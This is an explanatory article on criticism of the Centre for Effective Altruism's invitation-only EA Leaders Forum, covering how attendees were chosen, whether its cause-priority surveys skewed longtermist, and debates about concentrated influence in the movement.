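# Criticism of the EA Leaders Forum: closed invitations, unrepresentative surveys and concentrated influence

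## What is the EA Leaders Forum, and who decides who is invited?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on what they find, mostly through donations or their choice of career. The movement has no membership list or elections. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is an organisation that exists to support the movement itself. It runs the EA Global conferences, supports local and university groups, and operates the EA Forum, a website where people publicly debate a wide range of topics, including CEA. It ended 2025 with 66 core staff, according to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026).

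People in the movement disagree about which problems deserve its money and talent. Some work on global health and poverty and others on animal welfare, and CEA groups both as near-term causes in its surveys. Others work on existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, above all from advanced AI and engineered pandemics. Much of the support for that work comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Others do meta work, which includes building the movement, raising money for it and comparing causes. For example, a student group that persuades people to donate to a malaria net charity does meta work, while the charity itself does direct work.

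The EA Leaders Forum is an invitation-only meeting of a few dozen people that CEA has run since 2016, later under the names Coordination Forum and Meta Coordination Forum. It is easily confused with the EA Forum, the website where most criticism of the meeting appeared. Critics make two complaints, both of which depend on who attends. They say that the meeting's surveys overrepresented longtermist organisations and that readers took the results for the view of the whole movement. They also say that a private meeting of unelected people concentrates influence over the movement in a few hands.

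### A meeting that shrank and changed its name

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) first intended the forum as a space where core members of the community could coordinate and discuss strategy, according to *Mistakes we've made*, CEA's public list of its own failings. The first meeting, in 2016, was the largest on record and had no particular topic. CEA invited about 100 people, and 62 came. These figures come from Aaron Gertler, who wrote up the 2019 survey for CEA in *EA Leaders Forum: Survey on EA priorities* and answered questions below it.

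In 2017 the organisers narrowed the agenda to the movement's own strategy, the health of its community and the risks it faced, so they invited fewer people. The meeting took place that August, and 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, surveyed the attendees. By 2019 the initial invitation list had 58 names.

The 2020 meeting took place online, and CEA dropped "Leaders" from the name. CEA's executive director, Max Dalton, had written the year before that calling the event the "EA Leaders Forum" was probably a mistake. *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (Dalton, 2020) reports that 30 people attended the "Virtual Coordination Forum", mostly leaders and experienced staff of established EA organisations. They discussed the movement's relationship to longtermism and the audience it should try to reach, both important questions for a movement split over causes.

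Sources differ on when "Meta" entered the name. *Meta Coordination Forum*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum discussion website, dates the new name to 2022, though an editor added that date only in a later revision. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023) describes the event as a successor to past "Leaders Forums" and "Coordination Forums", which suggests that the name was new that year. The previous meeting probably took place in July 2022, but that date comes from a single reply to a reader's question, and the person replying was not certain.

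The organisers expected 43 people at the September 2023 meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area. A year later, 39 people met near Santa Cruz, according to the organisers' summary, *Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024). The evidence for a 2025 meeting is a handful of memos that people wrote for it and then published. In one, Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), of the donation-pledge organisation Giving What We Can, reported on the state of charitable giving inspired by EA. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, turned his memo into a widely read post, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025).

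### How three people chose the list in 2019

Max Dalton gave the most detailed account of an invitation round, that of the 2019 forum, in reply to a critic who thought organisations working on global poverty were missing. Dalton was CEA's interim executive director when the forum took place and its permanent head when he described it.

Amy Labenz, who ran the event, drew up a longlist of possible attendees and asked some advisers outside CEA to suggest names. Labenz, Dalton and Julia Wise, a CEA colleague, then voted yes, no or maybe on each person, often adding comments. After looking at the votes, Labenz decided who to invite.

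The outside advisers could suggest names but had no vote, and Dalton did not say who they were. He mentioned no quota for causes or regions, and no rule for when a mixture of yes and maybe votes led to an invitation. Three employees of one organisation therefore chose the attendees, and one of them made the final decision. This would be an ordinary way to plan a retreat but is an odder way to choose attendees for an "EA Leaders Forum", and Dalton more or less agreed. He expected that the result was "somewhat biased by our networks", admitted that the criteria had been loose, and proposed thinking of the attendees as "some people who CEA staff think it would be useful to get together".

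CEA had a loose criterion for invitations. Gertler explained that it looked for people who try to shape the overall direction of the movement, whatever cause they favour, rather than people who mostly do direct research within one cause. He first described this as a focus on "movement building", then corrected himself after checking with Labenz. The meeting was about the movement's goals, health and trajectory, including whether it should grow at all, and bringing in new people was only part of that.

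His example was the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed-net charity that many EA donors fund. Gertler knew of no one on its staff with both a strong interest in the movement as a whole and relevant experience of building it, and he doubted that its chief executive, Rob Mather, would get much out of most of the sessions. CEA did invite employees of DeepMind, the AI laboratory, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. Gertler said that invitees from such single-cause organisations often had a background in movement building, and that one invitee had run at least three major projects in three different areas.

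The critic accepted the aim but objected to the method. Anyone can list the organisations that build the movement and ask each to send a representative. Listing the people who shape its direction is, the critic wrote, a "much more subjective (and network-reliant) exercise". The people choosing can only pick those whose influence they have noticed, and they notice it most easily among people they already work with or meet at events. Gertler's own example tends to support this. "Not aware of any" describes what CEA staff knew, and there could have been a suitable person at a malaria charity whom they had never met.

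The alternative might not have produced a better meeting. Somebody at CEA would still have had to decide which organisations counted as movement builders, and influential people who didn't work for one would have been left out. But outsiders could have checked the result, because an organisation missing from a published list can ask why and point to its work. A person left out because fewer than three voters saw them as shaping the movement's direction has no comparable basis for an appeal. Gertler did concede that some of the groups the critic had named, including One for the World, which raises money for global poverty charities, were more focused on movement building than some of the organisations CEA had invited.

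The criterion's wording also favoured no particular cause, but CEA later acknowledged on its list of mistakes that its invitations between 2016 and 2019 had become increasingly skewed towards organisations with a longtermist worldview or a focus on global catastrophic risks.

### The invitees CEA would not confirm

More basically, nobody outside CEA could see the invitation list in 2019. In a comment on the survey post, a reader named nine organisations, including the charity evaluator GiveWell, the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship and the research group Rethink Priorities, and asked whether CEA had invited them and, if not, why.

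Two of the answers came from the organisations themselves. Someone from LessWrong, a discussion website about rationality with a long-standing interest in AI risk, wrote that CEA had invited nobody from the site and that he knew of no reason, although he had been invited the year before. He had the impression that CEA had just invited fewer people overall. A representative of Rethink Charity, an umbrella for several EA projects, reported invitations in previous years but none in 2019 for Rethink Charity or its associated projects, including Rethink Priorities and a network that supported local groups.

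These two cases are good evidence that invitations had become more restricted. They are weaker evidence of a shift towards longtermism, because LessWrong is not known for focusing on near-term causes. But readers had only the cases that people volunteered, so they could not tell whether invitations had been cut generally or selectively.

CEA declined to fill in the rest. Gertler said that some organisations work mostly with people outside EA, where the movement's reputation is mixed, and prefer not to advertise the connection. If he answered for every organisation except those, readers could identify them. He had planned to give a yes or no for each of the nine, but one of them asked him not to when he consulted it. CEA also worried that people would read too much into a fairly ad hoc selection.

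The reader who had asked was unconvinced and questioned whether this was the real reason. The reader argued that an invitation to an EA event was unlikely to embarrass the organisations, since nearly all of them worked within EA, and that few outsiders read the website anyway. In the reader's view, CEA could either keep a meeting secret or make it public and disclose who attended, but had chosen an unsatisfying middle course. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that had sent someone to the forum, defended CEA. He argued that an all-or-nothing rule would probably lead CEA to stop publishing anything from its meetings, and that organisations can reasonably differ in how closely they want the public to associate them with EA.

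Gertler's explanation is believable, since a request from one named organisation is a specific and rather awkward thing to invent. But the decision he was explaining protected a few organisations by making the whole selection impossible to check. He added that several of the nine did have "representatives" of a sort, because CEA had invited people who worked for them, sat on their boards or advised them. That makes the forum look less narrow, and it also shows how little a list of employers reveals about people who each hold several positions.

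### Wider advice in 2023, chosen themes in 2024

By 2023 CEA published names as well as a description of the procedure. Its events team drew up the invitation list in consultation with Claire Zabel and James Snowden, both grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder (since renamed Coefficient Giving), and took suggestions from the first people it invited. The aim had also changed, and the organisers now wanted a group roughly representative of the meta work then under way, with a sensible split between, for instance, promoting effective giving, spreading EA principles and recruiting people to work on existential risk. Some invitees led organisations or teams, and others had expertise that the organisers thought the rest could learn from.

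They also warned that an invitation did not prove someone was trustworthy. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors, had collapsed the previous November.

More people had a say than in 2019, but the list still grew out of existing networks, because invitees who suggest further invitees suggest people they know. The two outside advisers whom CEA named both worked for the organisation whose grants much of the meta work depended on. They probably knew the field as well as anyone, so there was good reason to consult them, but critics also have reason to worry about their influence over what counts as "representative".

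Readers checked that word against the 31 names that CEA published. One of them found only one person working primarily on animal advocacy, Lewis Bollard, and calculated that one in 43 people was about 2 per cent, less than he would have guessed for animal work's share of meta spending. That figure is a minimum, because the 43 include 12 people who stayed anonymous, some of whom may also work on animal advocacy. Another commenter replied that almost nobody on the list did meta work for a single cause, and that many people who did such work for AI safety had not been invited either.

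People who ran national and city groups had a stronger case. A co-director of the Dutch national organisation pointed out that nobody on the public list ran a group like his, and a colleague added that dozens of people now did so professionally, in daily contact with ordinary members. The forum's organisers replied that they had invited a few people who worked more closely with ordinary members, but that some could not come or did not want their names published. They said they were not sure they had struck the right balance.

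The Centre for Effective Altruism (2024) said it had invited people to the 2024 forum mainly for their ability to develop and carry out strategies on the event's two themes, the EA brand and funding. Some balance across meta work was a secondary aim. The list therefore included specialists who led no meta organisation, and one reader who had spent many years in the movement was surprised that he had never substantially interacted with perhaps a third to a half of the people named. An organiser replied that CEA had not selected for connections or length of service.

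Selecting by theme is easier to defend than selecting "leaders", because outsiders can at least ask what an invitee knows about fundraising. But it shifts the discretion to whoever sets the themes. The same organiser said CEA had chosen brand and funding partly because attendees had identified them as two of the biggest challenges, so attendees influenced the themes that were then used to help select attendees.

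Turnover was still considerable. Of the 31 people on the public list for 2023, 14 were also among the 31 for 2024, including Labenz, Wise, Zabel and MacAskill. Both organisations that had complained in 2019 were represented again. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was on the 2023 list, and Marcus Davis, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, was on the 2024 list.

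## Did the forum's surveys overrepresent longtermist organisations?

Jacy Reese answered the 2017 survey, then objected to how 80,000 Hours presented it. He sorted the respondents by employer and, excluding five with no affiliation, counted 14 from meta organisations, 12.5 from far-future organisations, 3 from poverty organisations and 1.5 from animal organisations. The half-points come from his own employer, the Sentience Institute, which he split evenly between animal welfare and the long-term future. He wrote in a comment on 80,000 Hours' announcement that nobody should be surprised that such a group favoured meta and far-future work.

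The forum's 2017 survey heavily favoured longtermist organisations. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), respondents judged which of four donation funds did the most good per dollar. The long-term future fund got 11.75 votes, the fund for building the EA community 6.75, global development 2.75 and animal welfare 1.75, with ties split. The median respondent thought the long-term and community funds were about 20 times as cost-effective as the global development fund. Yet in a survey of 1,450 people in the wider movement, 41 per cent had named poverty reduction as their top priority.

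80,000 Hours wanted at least one respondent, regardless of cause, from every organisation that had full-time staff and belonged to the movement through its origins or leadership. This rule excluded the Against Malaria Foundation. Reese suspected that any such rule would favour far-future organisations, because their field is newer and more of them began after the movement had formed. He also pointed out that the list omitted the Good Food Institute, although its founders had explicitly built it on EA principles.

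80,000 Hours conceded that GiveWell, with its very large budget, had contributed only one vote, and that people who specialised in a single cause tended to skip the question. But it also noted that the nine respondents who compared causes for a living gave global development and animal welfare half a vote in total, and that most of the group had started out favouring one of those causes and later changed their minds. That makes it less likely that respondents were just backing their employers, but it doesn't address Reese's other worry, groupthink. If two people favour the far future because of the same calculation by the same philosopher, their two votes contain little more information than one. Reese suggested asking leaders to weigh individual arguments instead.

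This mattered more because 80,000 Hours advised donors who broadly accepted EA ideas to adjust their views of the causes "quite a bit" in response to the survey result.

### Who answered in 2019

In the summer of 2019, CEA and 80,000 Hours sent a new survey to 56 people, and 33 answered. Gertler (2019) published the results in *EA Leaders Forum*, with a count of respondents by employer. Six worked for Open Philanthropy and four for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group on existential risk. CEA and 80,000 Hours had three each, and the Global Priorities Institute and the Effective Altruism Foundation had two each. Seven other organisations had one each: Animal Charity Evaluators, the Good Food Institute, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Effective Giving. Three more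 respondents worked for organisations so small that naming them would have identified the respondents, and three were donors or advisers.

No respondent came from GiveWell or a named global health charity. Applying Reese's categories to the 2019 list gives a result similar to his. His list did not include the Effective Altruism Foundation or Effective Giving, which the table counts as far future and meta respectively.

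| Employer's focus | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 14 | 15 |
| Far future | 12.5 | 10 |
| Global poverty | 3 | 0 |
| Animal welfare | 1.5 | 2 |

These labels are rough. Open Philanthropy counts as meta here, although it funded both malaria nets and AI safety. Many people at meta organisations also had strong views about causes.

Respondents then divided the movement's resources for the next five years, meaning money from Open Philanthropy and other large donors plus the work and influence of the thousand or so most engaged people. On average they gave 54.3 per cent to long-term causes, 23.5 per cent to near-term causes and 20.3 per cent to meta work. The remainder went to priorities they added themselves.

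The respondents gave near-term causes a larger share of resources than might be expected from where they worked. Two of the 27 with a named employer, or about 7 per cent, worked for a near-term organisation, but the group gave those causes nearly a quarter of the resources. We can't infer from this what a broader group would have given.

### The critique, and what CEA conceded

The most thorough criticism came from the commenter who had preferred a list of organisations to a list of influential people. This critic thought the respondents' employers looked like the organisations focused on longtermism or existential risk, rather than those most involved in building the movement. About half the respondents were in London, if that includes Oxford and Cambridge, and 30 per cent were in the San Francisco Bay Area. The critic named seven groups they thought should have been included, among them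 GiveWell, Charity Entrepreneurship and Vegan Outreach. Respondents wanted roughly 30 per cent of resources to go to AI, and the critic argued that this result should be interpreted quite differently if CEA had disproportionately left out people who favour other causes.

Near the top of the write-up, Gertler warned that the results were a snapshot of a small group and did not represent "even every leader of an EA organization". He referred readers who wanted a more representative sample to the EA Survey, which was open to anyone in the movement. The critic thought this warning made the respondents sound like a more or less random handful of leaders. CEA had in fact picked people for their role in shaping the movement, but Gertler did not say so in the post.

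The critic was right about this, I think most survey researchers would agree.

Warning readers that the sample is small prepares them for imprecise figures, but they also need to know which way the sample leans to judge whether 54.3 per cent is too high or too low.

In his replies Gertler agreed that the event "did skew longtermist" and said he would not put much stock in the cause figures, since most people had probably answered very quickly. Another reader's arithmetic supports his doubt, since the average of 3.5 per cent for wild animal welfare would mean about 35 of the thousand most engaged people, when the leading EA group in that field employed eight, most of them part-time. Gertler still thought the data had some use for spotting extremes. For example, it would have been worth knowing if the median respondent had given wild animals nothing.

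He also defended the invitations. CEA had invited people from three of the seven groups the critic named, but they had either not filled in the survey or not come. He thought the list of employers would have looked more diverse if everyone had responded.

Max Dalton admitted that CEA's networks had probably biased the invitations. He also said the post's title encouraged people to read it as "EA leaders think these are the priorities" and to change their own views accordingly. He thought they should have updated less, given how CEA had chosen the respondents. He added that CEA had a history of "pushing longtermism in somewhat underhand ways", and gave the example of an EA handbook that he had published without consulting enough researchers outside longtermism, and which probably gave AI safety too much space. He thought it reasonable for readers to be suspicious of CEA on this subject.

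Dalton had little to gain by saying so, so his account is better evidence of a longtermist lean than any count of employers. He suggested that CEA might in future pay an independent contractor to find people who had spent more than two years thinking full-time about how to compare causes, and survey them instead. The contractor would then judge who is an expert, instead of CEA judging who is influential, but the survey still wouldn't measure what the movement as a whole believes.

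### How much the missing answers could matter

Selection bias arises when the people asked, or the people who answer, differ from the group they are meant to represent. Gertler's defence concerns the people who didn't answer. If the 23 who did not respond had given long-term causes 30 per cent on average, the mean for all 56 would have been (33 × 54.3 + 23 × 30) ÷ 56, or about 44 per cent, compared with 54.3 per cent for the 33 who did respond.

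The 30 per cent is hypothetical, and nobody knows what the 23 non-respondents thought. They may have been less longtermist than the rest, which would fit Gertler's remark about the missing groups, or they may have been busy. The example shows only that non-response could have moved the headline figure by ten points. If all 23 had given nothing to long-term causes, the mean would still have been 32 per cent. Even a perfect response rate would have shown only the views of the people CEA invited, so it would not have corrected any bias in the invitations.

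### Todd's defence: the leaders match the core

In 2020, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours asked whom the forum was supposed to represent. Critics usually compared it with the EA Survey, which had about 2,500 respondents in 2019. Todd saw no obvious reason to set priorities by a survey that anyone could take. But the 2019 survey had asked respondents to rate their own engagement from 1 to 5, so he could look at the most engaged separately. A 5 meant heavy involvement, such as leading a local group or working at an EA organisation, while a 3 meant, for example, subscribing to a podcast or going to local events.

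About 450 people chose 5. Of these, 48 per cent named a longtermist cause as the most important, 28 per cent meta work and 24 per cent a near-term cause, close to the forum's averages. Among people who chose 4 or 5, the longtermist share was 43 per cent and the near-term share 33 per cent. Among those who chose 3, the most popular causes were global poverty (29.8 per cent) and climate change (19.5 per cent). Todd concluded that the forum reflected the most engaged 1,000 to 2,000 people pretty well, and that the real divide was between this core and people who were newer or less involved.

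The match is better for 1,000 people than for 2,000. Todd estimated that about 1,000 people in the movement were at level 5, so a group of 2,000 has to include people at level 4. In that larger group, the longtermist share was 11 points lower than the forum's and the near-term share was more than a third higher. Todd called these differences "fairly modest".

Todd had stronger evidence from a sample that one of his opponents had proposed. In *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* (2018), Joey Savoie had argued that public materials about EA should match what a suitably broad selection of its members think, and had suggested users of the EA Forum website as a good proxy. Todd found that these users' priorities also resembled the leaders'.

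All these comparisons are between answers to different questions, as Todd acknowledged. The forum's respondents described an ideal portfolio, while the EA Survey's respondents named a top cause. If 100 people would all give 54 per cent of resources to long-term causes and 24 per cent to near-term ones, all 100 would name a long-term cause as their top one, and the near-term share would fall to zero. If 48 per cent of a group put long-term causes first and would give them 60 per cent of resources, while everyone else would give them 25 per cent, the group's average portfolio would be about 42 per cent long-term. Similar percentages on the two questions are therefore only weak evidence of similar views.

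### Did the dissenters leave?

A commenter named Denise argued that longtermism had become dominant in the movement. People who disagreed with it might now describe themselves as less engaged, or stop identifying with EA, even though they donated as much as before and had the same career plans. If so, the most engaged people would agree with the leaders because those who disagreed no longer called themselves highly engaged. Another commenter shared the worry and thought this was a poor way to achieve representativeness, writing that it would be better if people had stayed and changed their minds.

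The engagement scale adds to the difficulty because working at an EA organisation or attending EA Global counts towards a high score, and both are probably easier for someone who shares the priorities of the people hiring and organising. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities but does neither might score a 3.

David Moss, who had helped Todd prepare the data, replied with figures going back to 2017. Among all EA Survey respondents, support for longtermist causes had grown while support for global poverty had declined. Among users of the EA Forum website, views had been more stable and closer to the leaders' throughout. Moss thought website membership was a safer measure than the engagement scale because the website hosted discussion of many causes. Many people had also switched to longtermist causes, especially AI. But he acknowledged that people who disagreed might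 have been leaving since before 2017.

Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that 42 per cent of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent had moved towards the long-term future. When respondents had to pick one broad cause, 41 per cent of the entire sample chose the long-term future, more than chose any other. So support for longtermism extended well beyond the forum. But the survey didn't cover people who had left the movement, so it can't show whether they outnumbered those who changed their minds.

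One commenter said they knew many more people who had converted to longtermism than people who had left the community over it. Another replied that some of these conversions might be only apparent. The second commenter said they might look like a convert from the outside, but were fairly agnostic and had put the community's preferences ahead of their own.

Todd accepted that departures might be part of the explanation, but he argued that this would be a different problem. The movement would be losing people because its core favoured unusual causes, and the leaders would still represent that core. This is a fair reply to the claim that leaders are out of step with active members. It is weaker against the complaint that leaders' priorities had helped determine who stayed active. Todd conceded in a footnote that leaders might have caused the shift, but he thought decisions about the future should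 focus on the community as it existed.

### The surveys of 2023 and 2024

By 2023 non-response was a much smaller problem. Of the 45 people whom CEA asked, 41 answered the survey and 38 answered its main question about causes. On average, those 38 wanted about 65 per cent of the movement's resources to go towards reducing existential risk, including 47 per cent for risks from AI. They allotted 14 per cent to helping people in the near term, 12 per cent to helping animals and 9 per cent to other ways of improving the long-term future. Even if the seven people who did not answer the question about causes had all given existential risk nothing, the average would have been 55 per cent.

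The organisers also became more cautious in interpreting the results. In 2017, 80,000 Hours said its respondents included many of the movement's "most clever, informed and long-involved people". In 2023, CEA told readers to treat the results as the average opinion of people who had accepted an invitation, and said it did not consider the group expert at allocating resources.

A few months later, researchers asked the wider movement a similar question in a supplement to the EA Survey. About 600 people took part, and those who answered this question gave an average of 29.7 per cent of resources to global health and development, 18.7 per cent to farmed animals and 5.1 per cent to wild animals. Together, these near-term causes received more than half, about twice the share that the forum's respondents had given them. AI and other existential risks received 39 per cent. Highly engaged people gave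 somewhat more to AI and less to global health, but the differences were not dramatic. This is stronger evidence against Todd's view than anything available in 2020, because both groups were dividing up resources, though the categories differed and the respondents were volunteers.

The categories also changed between forum surveys. In 2019 the division of resources included meta work alongside the causes, while in 2023 CEA asked about meta work separately, which automatically raised the percentages for everything else. The last column of the table removes this effect by including only long-term and near-term causes.

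| Year | Answers | Long-term | Near-term | Long-term share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 33 of 56 invited | 54% | 24% | 70% |
| 2023 | 41 of 45 invited | 74% | 26% | 74% |
| 2024 | 25 attendees | 45% | 46% | 49% |

The apparent jump of 20 points between 2019 and 2023 shrinks to about four, but the fall in 2024 remains. Rethink Priorities, which ran the 2024 survey with CEA and 80,000 Hours, found that AI received about the same share as in 2019, while global health had risen from 10.9 to 16.2 per cent and farmed animals from 9.5 to 15.2 per cent. It cautioned that CEA had chosen attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding, so they might not be representative of the movement's decision-makers. The new wording may have contributed to the fall, but a change of attendees is a more plausible explanation for such a large drop in one year than a mass change of mind. If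 so, the critics of 2019 were right that the result depends heavily on who gets invited.

In 2024, Rethink Priorities and CEA also emailed a shorter survey about talent needs to roughly 100 EA-associated organisations beyond the forum's guest list. They received seven answers, and Rethink Priorities suspected that many of the emails had gone to junk folders. It reported what the seven said about funding, skills and hiring, but nothing about the division of resources between causes, so the survey could not show whether organisations outside the forum had different priorities.

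## Does a private meeting concentrate power in a few unelected people?

The second complaint is about power, so even a perfectly representative guest list would not resolve it. Critics rarely set out the argument in full, but it is roughly that a few funders and heads of organisations hold most of the influence over effective altruism, and that they meet in private, by invitation. They argue that the meeting builds trust and shared plans among these people, while outsiders can neither see nor contest what comes of it. Nobody disputes that attendance is by invitation, but the other claims need evidence.

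### What Cremer and Kemp asked for

Much of the later criticism borrows from two existential risk researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In 2021 they published a paper, and Cremer wrote an accompanying post with almost the same title but different recommendations.

Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued in *Democratising Risk* that the study of existential risk relies on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that there is value in humans becoming something more than human. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximise total well-being in the universe. Strong longtermism holds that, in at least some situations, we should choose whatever we expect to be best for the far future.

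Cremer and Kemp thought few people alive would accept all three. In one survey they cited, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Under the approach's original definition of existential catastrophe, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technological progress would count as one, as would extinction in a nuclear war. They wanted researchers to use surveys and public deliberation to find out what the rest of humanity thinks, and to make their policy recommendations more democratic.

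Cremer and Kemp's paper uses a definition from the political theorist Hélène Landemore that is useful for judging the forum. She calls a group an elite if random selection would be unlikely to produce it and it has the power to make decisions. The forum's attendees easily meet the first condition, but whether they meet the second is disputed.

Cremer's post *Democratising Risk, or how EA deals with critics* (2021) brought up the meeting. She wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper, largely because they feared it would offend funders, and that she didn't know whether the fear was warranted. Her proposed remedies included breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistleblowers, giving ordinary members some control over how funders distribute money, and making the leaders' forum and funding decisions transparent.

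Several funders answered in the comments. MacAskill offered to fund in-depth critical work, and another grantmaker promised that criticism of this kind would not count against anyone in his decisions. One reader thought the paper had provoked hostility mainly by asserting things it didn't argue for.

Cremer then drafted *EA Structural Reforms* for the funders who had said they wanted to support criticism. She put the ideas she was "pretty sure about" in list A, and proposed hiring someone full-time to work out how to implement each one and then do it. List B held ideas she thought deserved research first, after which they might move to list A.

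In list A, she asked only for more transparency about the forum. She didn't specify whether that meant publishing names, agendas or minutes, and she didn't ask for attendees to be elected. She proposed much bigger changes to funding. List A included a plan to make funding decisions collectively within five years. It would start with small experimental pots in a safe cause area, give experts suitable weight, and have random samples of members review an existing committee's decisions. List B went further and would have taken strategic, funding and hiring decisions away from the directors of EA organisations.

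### The questions after FTX

Soon after FTX collapsed in November 2022, Gideon Futerman, who was on the committee of EA Oxford, posted ten questions for the movement's leaders. In the first, he asked who attended the forum and who chose them, what decisions they made, how the meeting affected the movement's direction, and why the names were secret.

Futerman had assumed that people in the movement deferred to a small, unaccountable group because its members were unusually good at making decisions and noticing risks. If that competence justified their influence, their failure to notice the trouble at FTX weakened the justification. This reasoning was stronger than a general appeal to democracy.

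Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied, though he doubted that he was a good representative of EA leadership. He said the last two forums he had attended had no official agenda. Attendees wrote memos, put sessions on a shared schedule and worked out who to talk to. As far as he could tell, "basically no decisions get made" there, and the main purpose was to build trust and dig into difficult disagreements. He thought CEA's criteria for invitations kept changing, and that a lot depended on whom its staff knew well enough to feel comfortable inviting.

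Another commenter, more irritated, thought people were looking for someone in charge to blame when no one was in charge. He saw the forum as a get-together for some people to talk to each other, and saw no reason why they owed everyone else transparency.

Cremer returned to the subject in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Vox, January 2023), arguing that the collapse vindicated those who want institutions, rather than individuals with good intentions, to restrain excessive risk-taking. *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?* also urged the movement to adopt her recommendations and expressed surprise that people had discussed them so little in public since the collapse.

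A sceptic replied that nobody had shown in any detail how the reforms would have changed what happened at FTX. He said, for example, that many EA organisations already had whistleblower protection and that it had apparently made no difference. An FTX employee who knew of fraud could already have claimed legal protection and a reward worth millions of dollars from American regulators, so it was hard to see what an extra scheme for charities would have added. This is a good objection to using FTX as proof, but it weakens the case for opening up the forum less, because that case never depended on FTX.

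Some people were angry at MacAskill personally. Cremer said she had put proposals to him in his office ten months before the collapse, and Futerman asked why he had taken up none of them. Habryka guessed that MacAskill hadn't thought they were very good, and Habryka himself considered many of them potentially catastrophic. Others thought the blame unfair, because MacAskill was a philosopher who wrote books about EA and had no authority to impose reforms. That defence holds for Open Philanthropy's grants and most of Cremer's other proposals, but it is less convincing for the forum, because MacAskill sat on the board of Effective Ventures UK, part of the group of charities that housed CEA, and could at least have asked CEA to publish more about the event.

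About ten anonymous members of the movement published the longest criticism, *Doing EA Better* (2023), in the same month. It called EA "formally decentralised but informally centralised". It said that a handful of people controlled most of the funding, admission to the main EA Global conferences and dealings with the press, and that a few sat on the boards of many organisations. It also said that many of the most powerful people were, or had been, close friends, flatmates or partners. In 2019 one EA fund had disclosed grants to its grantmakers' own housemates. The paper's very long list of reforms includes one line on the forum, which is again a request for transparency.

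The anonymous critics' main example of unaccountable power was MacAskill's attempt to interest Elon Musk in buying Twitter together with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. MacAskill's messages to Musk mentioned sums of up to 15 billion dollars. The critics asked what a representative assembly of members would have said about it. That is a fair question, but the attempt took place in private text messages, so publishing everything that happened at the forum would not have exposed it.

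### Money matters more than the meeting

In a 2023 account of how decisions get made in EA, MacAskill wrote that he thought the movement was less centralised than many people believed, but several facts he gave support the critics' case. Open Philanthropy supplied around 70 per cent of the money for building the movement, and anyone who wanted to run a project costing a million dollars a year or more probably needed its support. He named 17 people, including himself, as senior figures. All of them worked or had worked at Open Philanthropy or in senior positions at Effective Ventures. Ten of the 17 appear on the public list of attendees for that September's forum, and others may have attended anonymously. MacAskill also listed the meeting among the ways in which EA is centralised.

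But he also pointed out that no person or organisation was responsible for EA as a whole. CEA, 80,000 Hours, Rethink Priorities and others made their own plans, and anyone could start a project and put "effective altruism" in its name. He called the movement a "do-ocracy", in which things happen because somebody decides to do them. He thought it was about as centralised overall as a fairly decentralised religious group.

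Michael Plant, a philosopher who works on happiness research, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He gave EA about 8 out of 10 for centralisation, against 2 or 3 for feminism or environmentalism. He argued that nobody was legally in charge but a very small group was in practice, and that people who set up an invitation-only "leaders' forum" could hardly complain if others assumed they ran things. Another commenter objected that Plant was treating funding as the only thing that counted. This commenter accepted that Open Philanthropy could in theory threaten to stop funding an organisation unless it obeyed, but didn't think it behaved like that, and said most decisions were made in many separate places.

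In its survey before the 2023 forum, CEA asked people how far their own organisation's priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy and to CEA, on a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The average was 4.4 for Open Philanthropy, just above the scale's midpoint of 4, and 2.1 for CEA.

These are people's impressions of their own organisations, and most people like to think of themselves as independent, so the first figure may be too low. Some of those invited worked for Open Philanthropy, and it isn't clear how they understood the question.

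The figures also don't show why organisations deferred. MacAskill distinguished three reasons for doing what someone wants: they can punish you, you trust their judgement, or they have given you good reasons. He thought the first was rare in EA. But a funder can have that kind of power without threatening anyone. According to Cremer, senior scholars tried to stop her paper because they feared the funders, who then said publicly that they had no objection to it.

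Influence over the movement is concentrated, as the critics say, but mainly in Open Philanthropy, its largest funder. CEA, which hosts the forum, has far less influence. If CEA had cancelled the meeting, Open Philanthropy would still have supplied most of the movement's money.

### What trust does without decisions

Habryka's reply is good evidence about decisions, since he had attended and was not a strong defender of the movement's leaders. But it doesn't settle the complaint, because trust is a kind of influence. A grantmaker who has spent several days arguing with someone knows whether she takes them seriously, but she knows much less about an applicant she has never met.

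When the Centre for Effective Altruism announced the 2023 meeting, it wrote that the event might increase trust and collaboration among the attendees, "possibly further entrenching their roles", and that it was trying to be more careful about this. It expected decisions made at the event to matter for months and relationships formed there for years. It also warned that it had an interest in making the event sound unimportant, since that would attract less scrutiny.

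An organiser has little reason to volunteer this, so the admission deserves some weight, but it was only a prediction. Testing it would require comparing the grants and jobs that attendees later received with those of similar people who did not attend. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the meeting from the reasons people were invited. The public lists offer rough evidence against the prediction, since more than half the names changed between 2023 and 2024.

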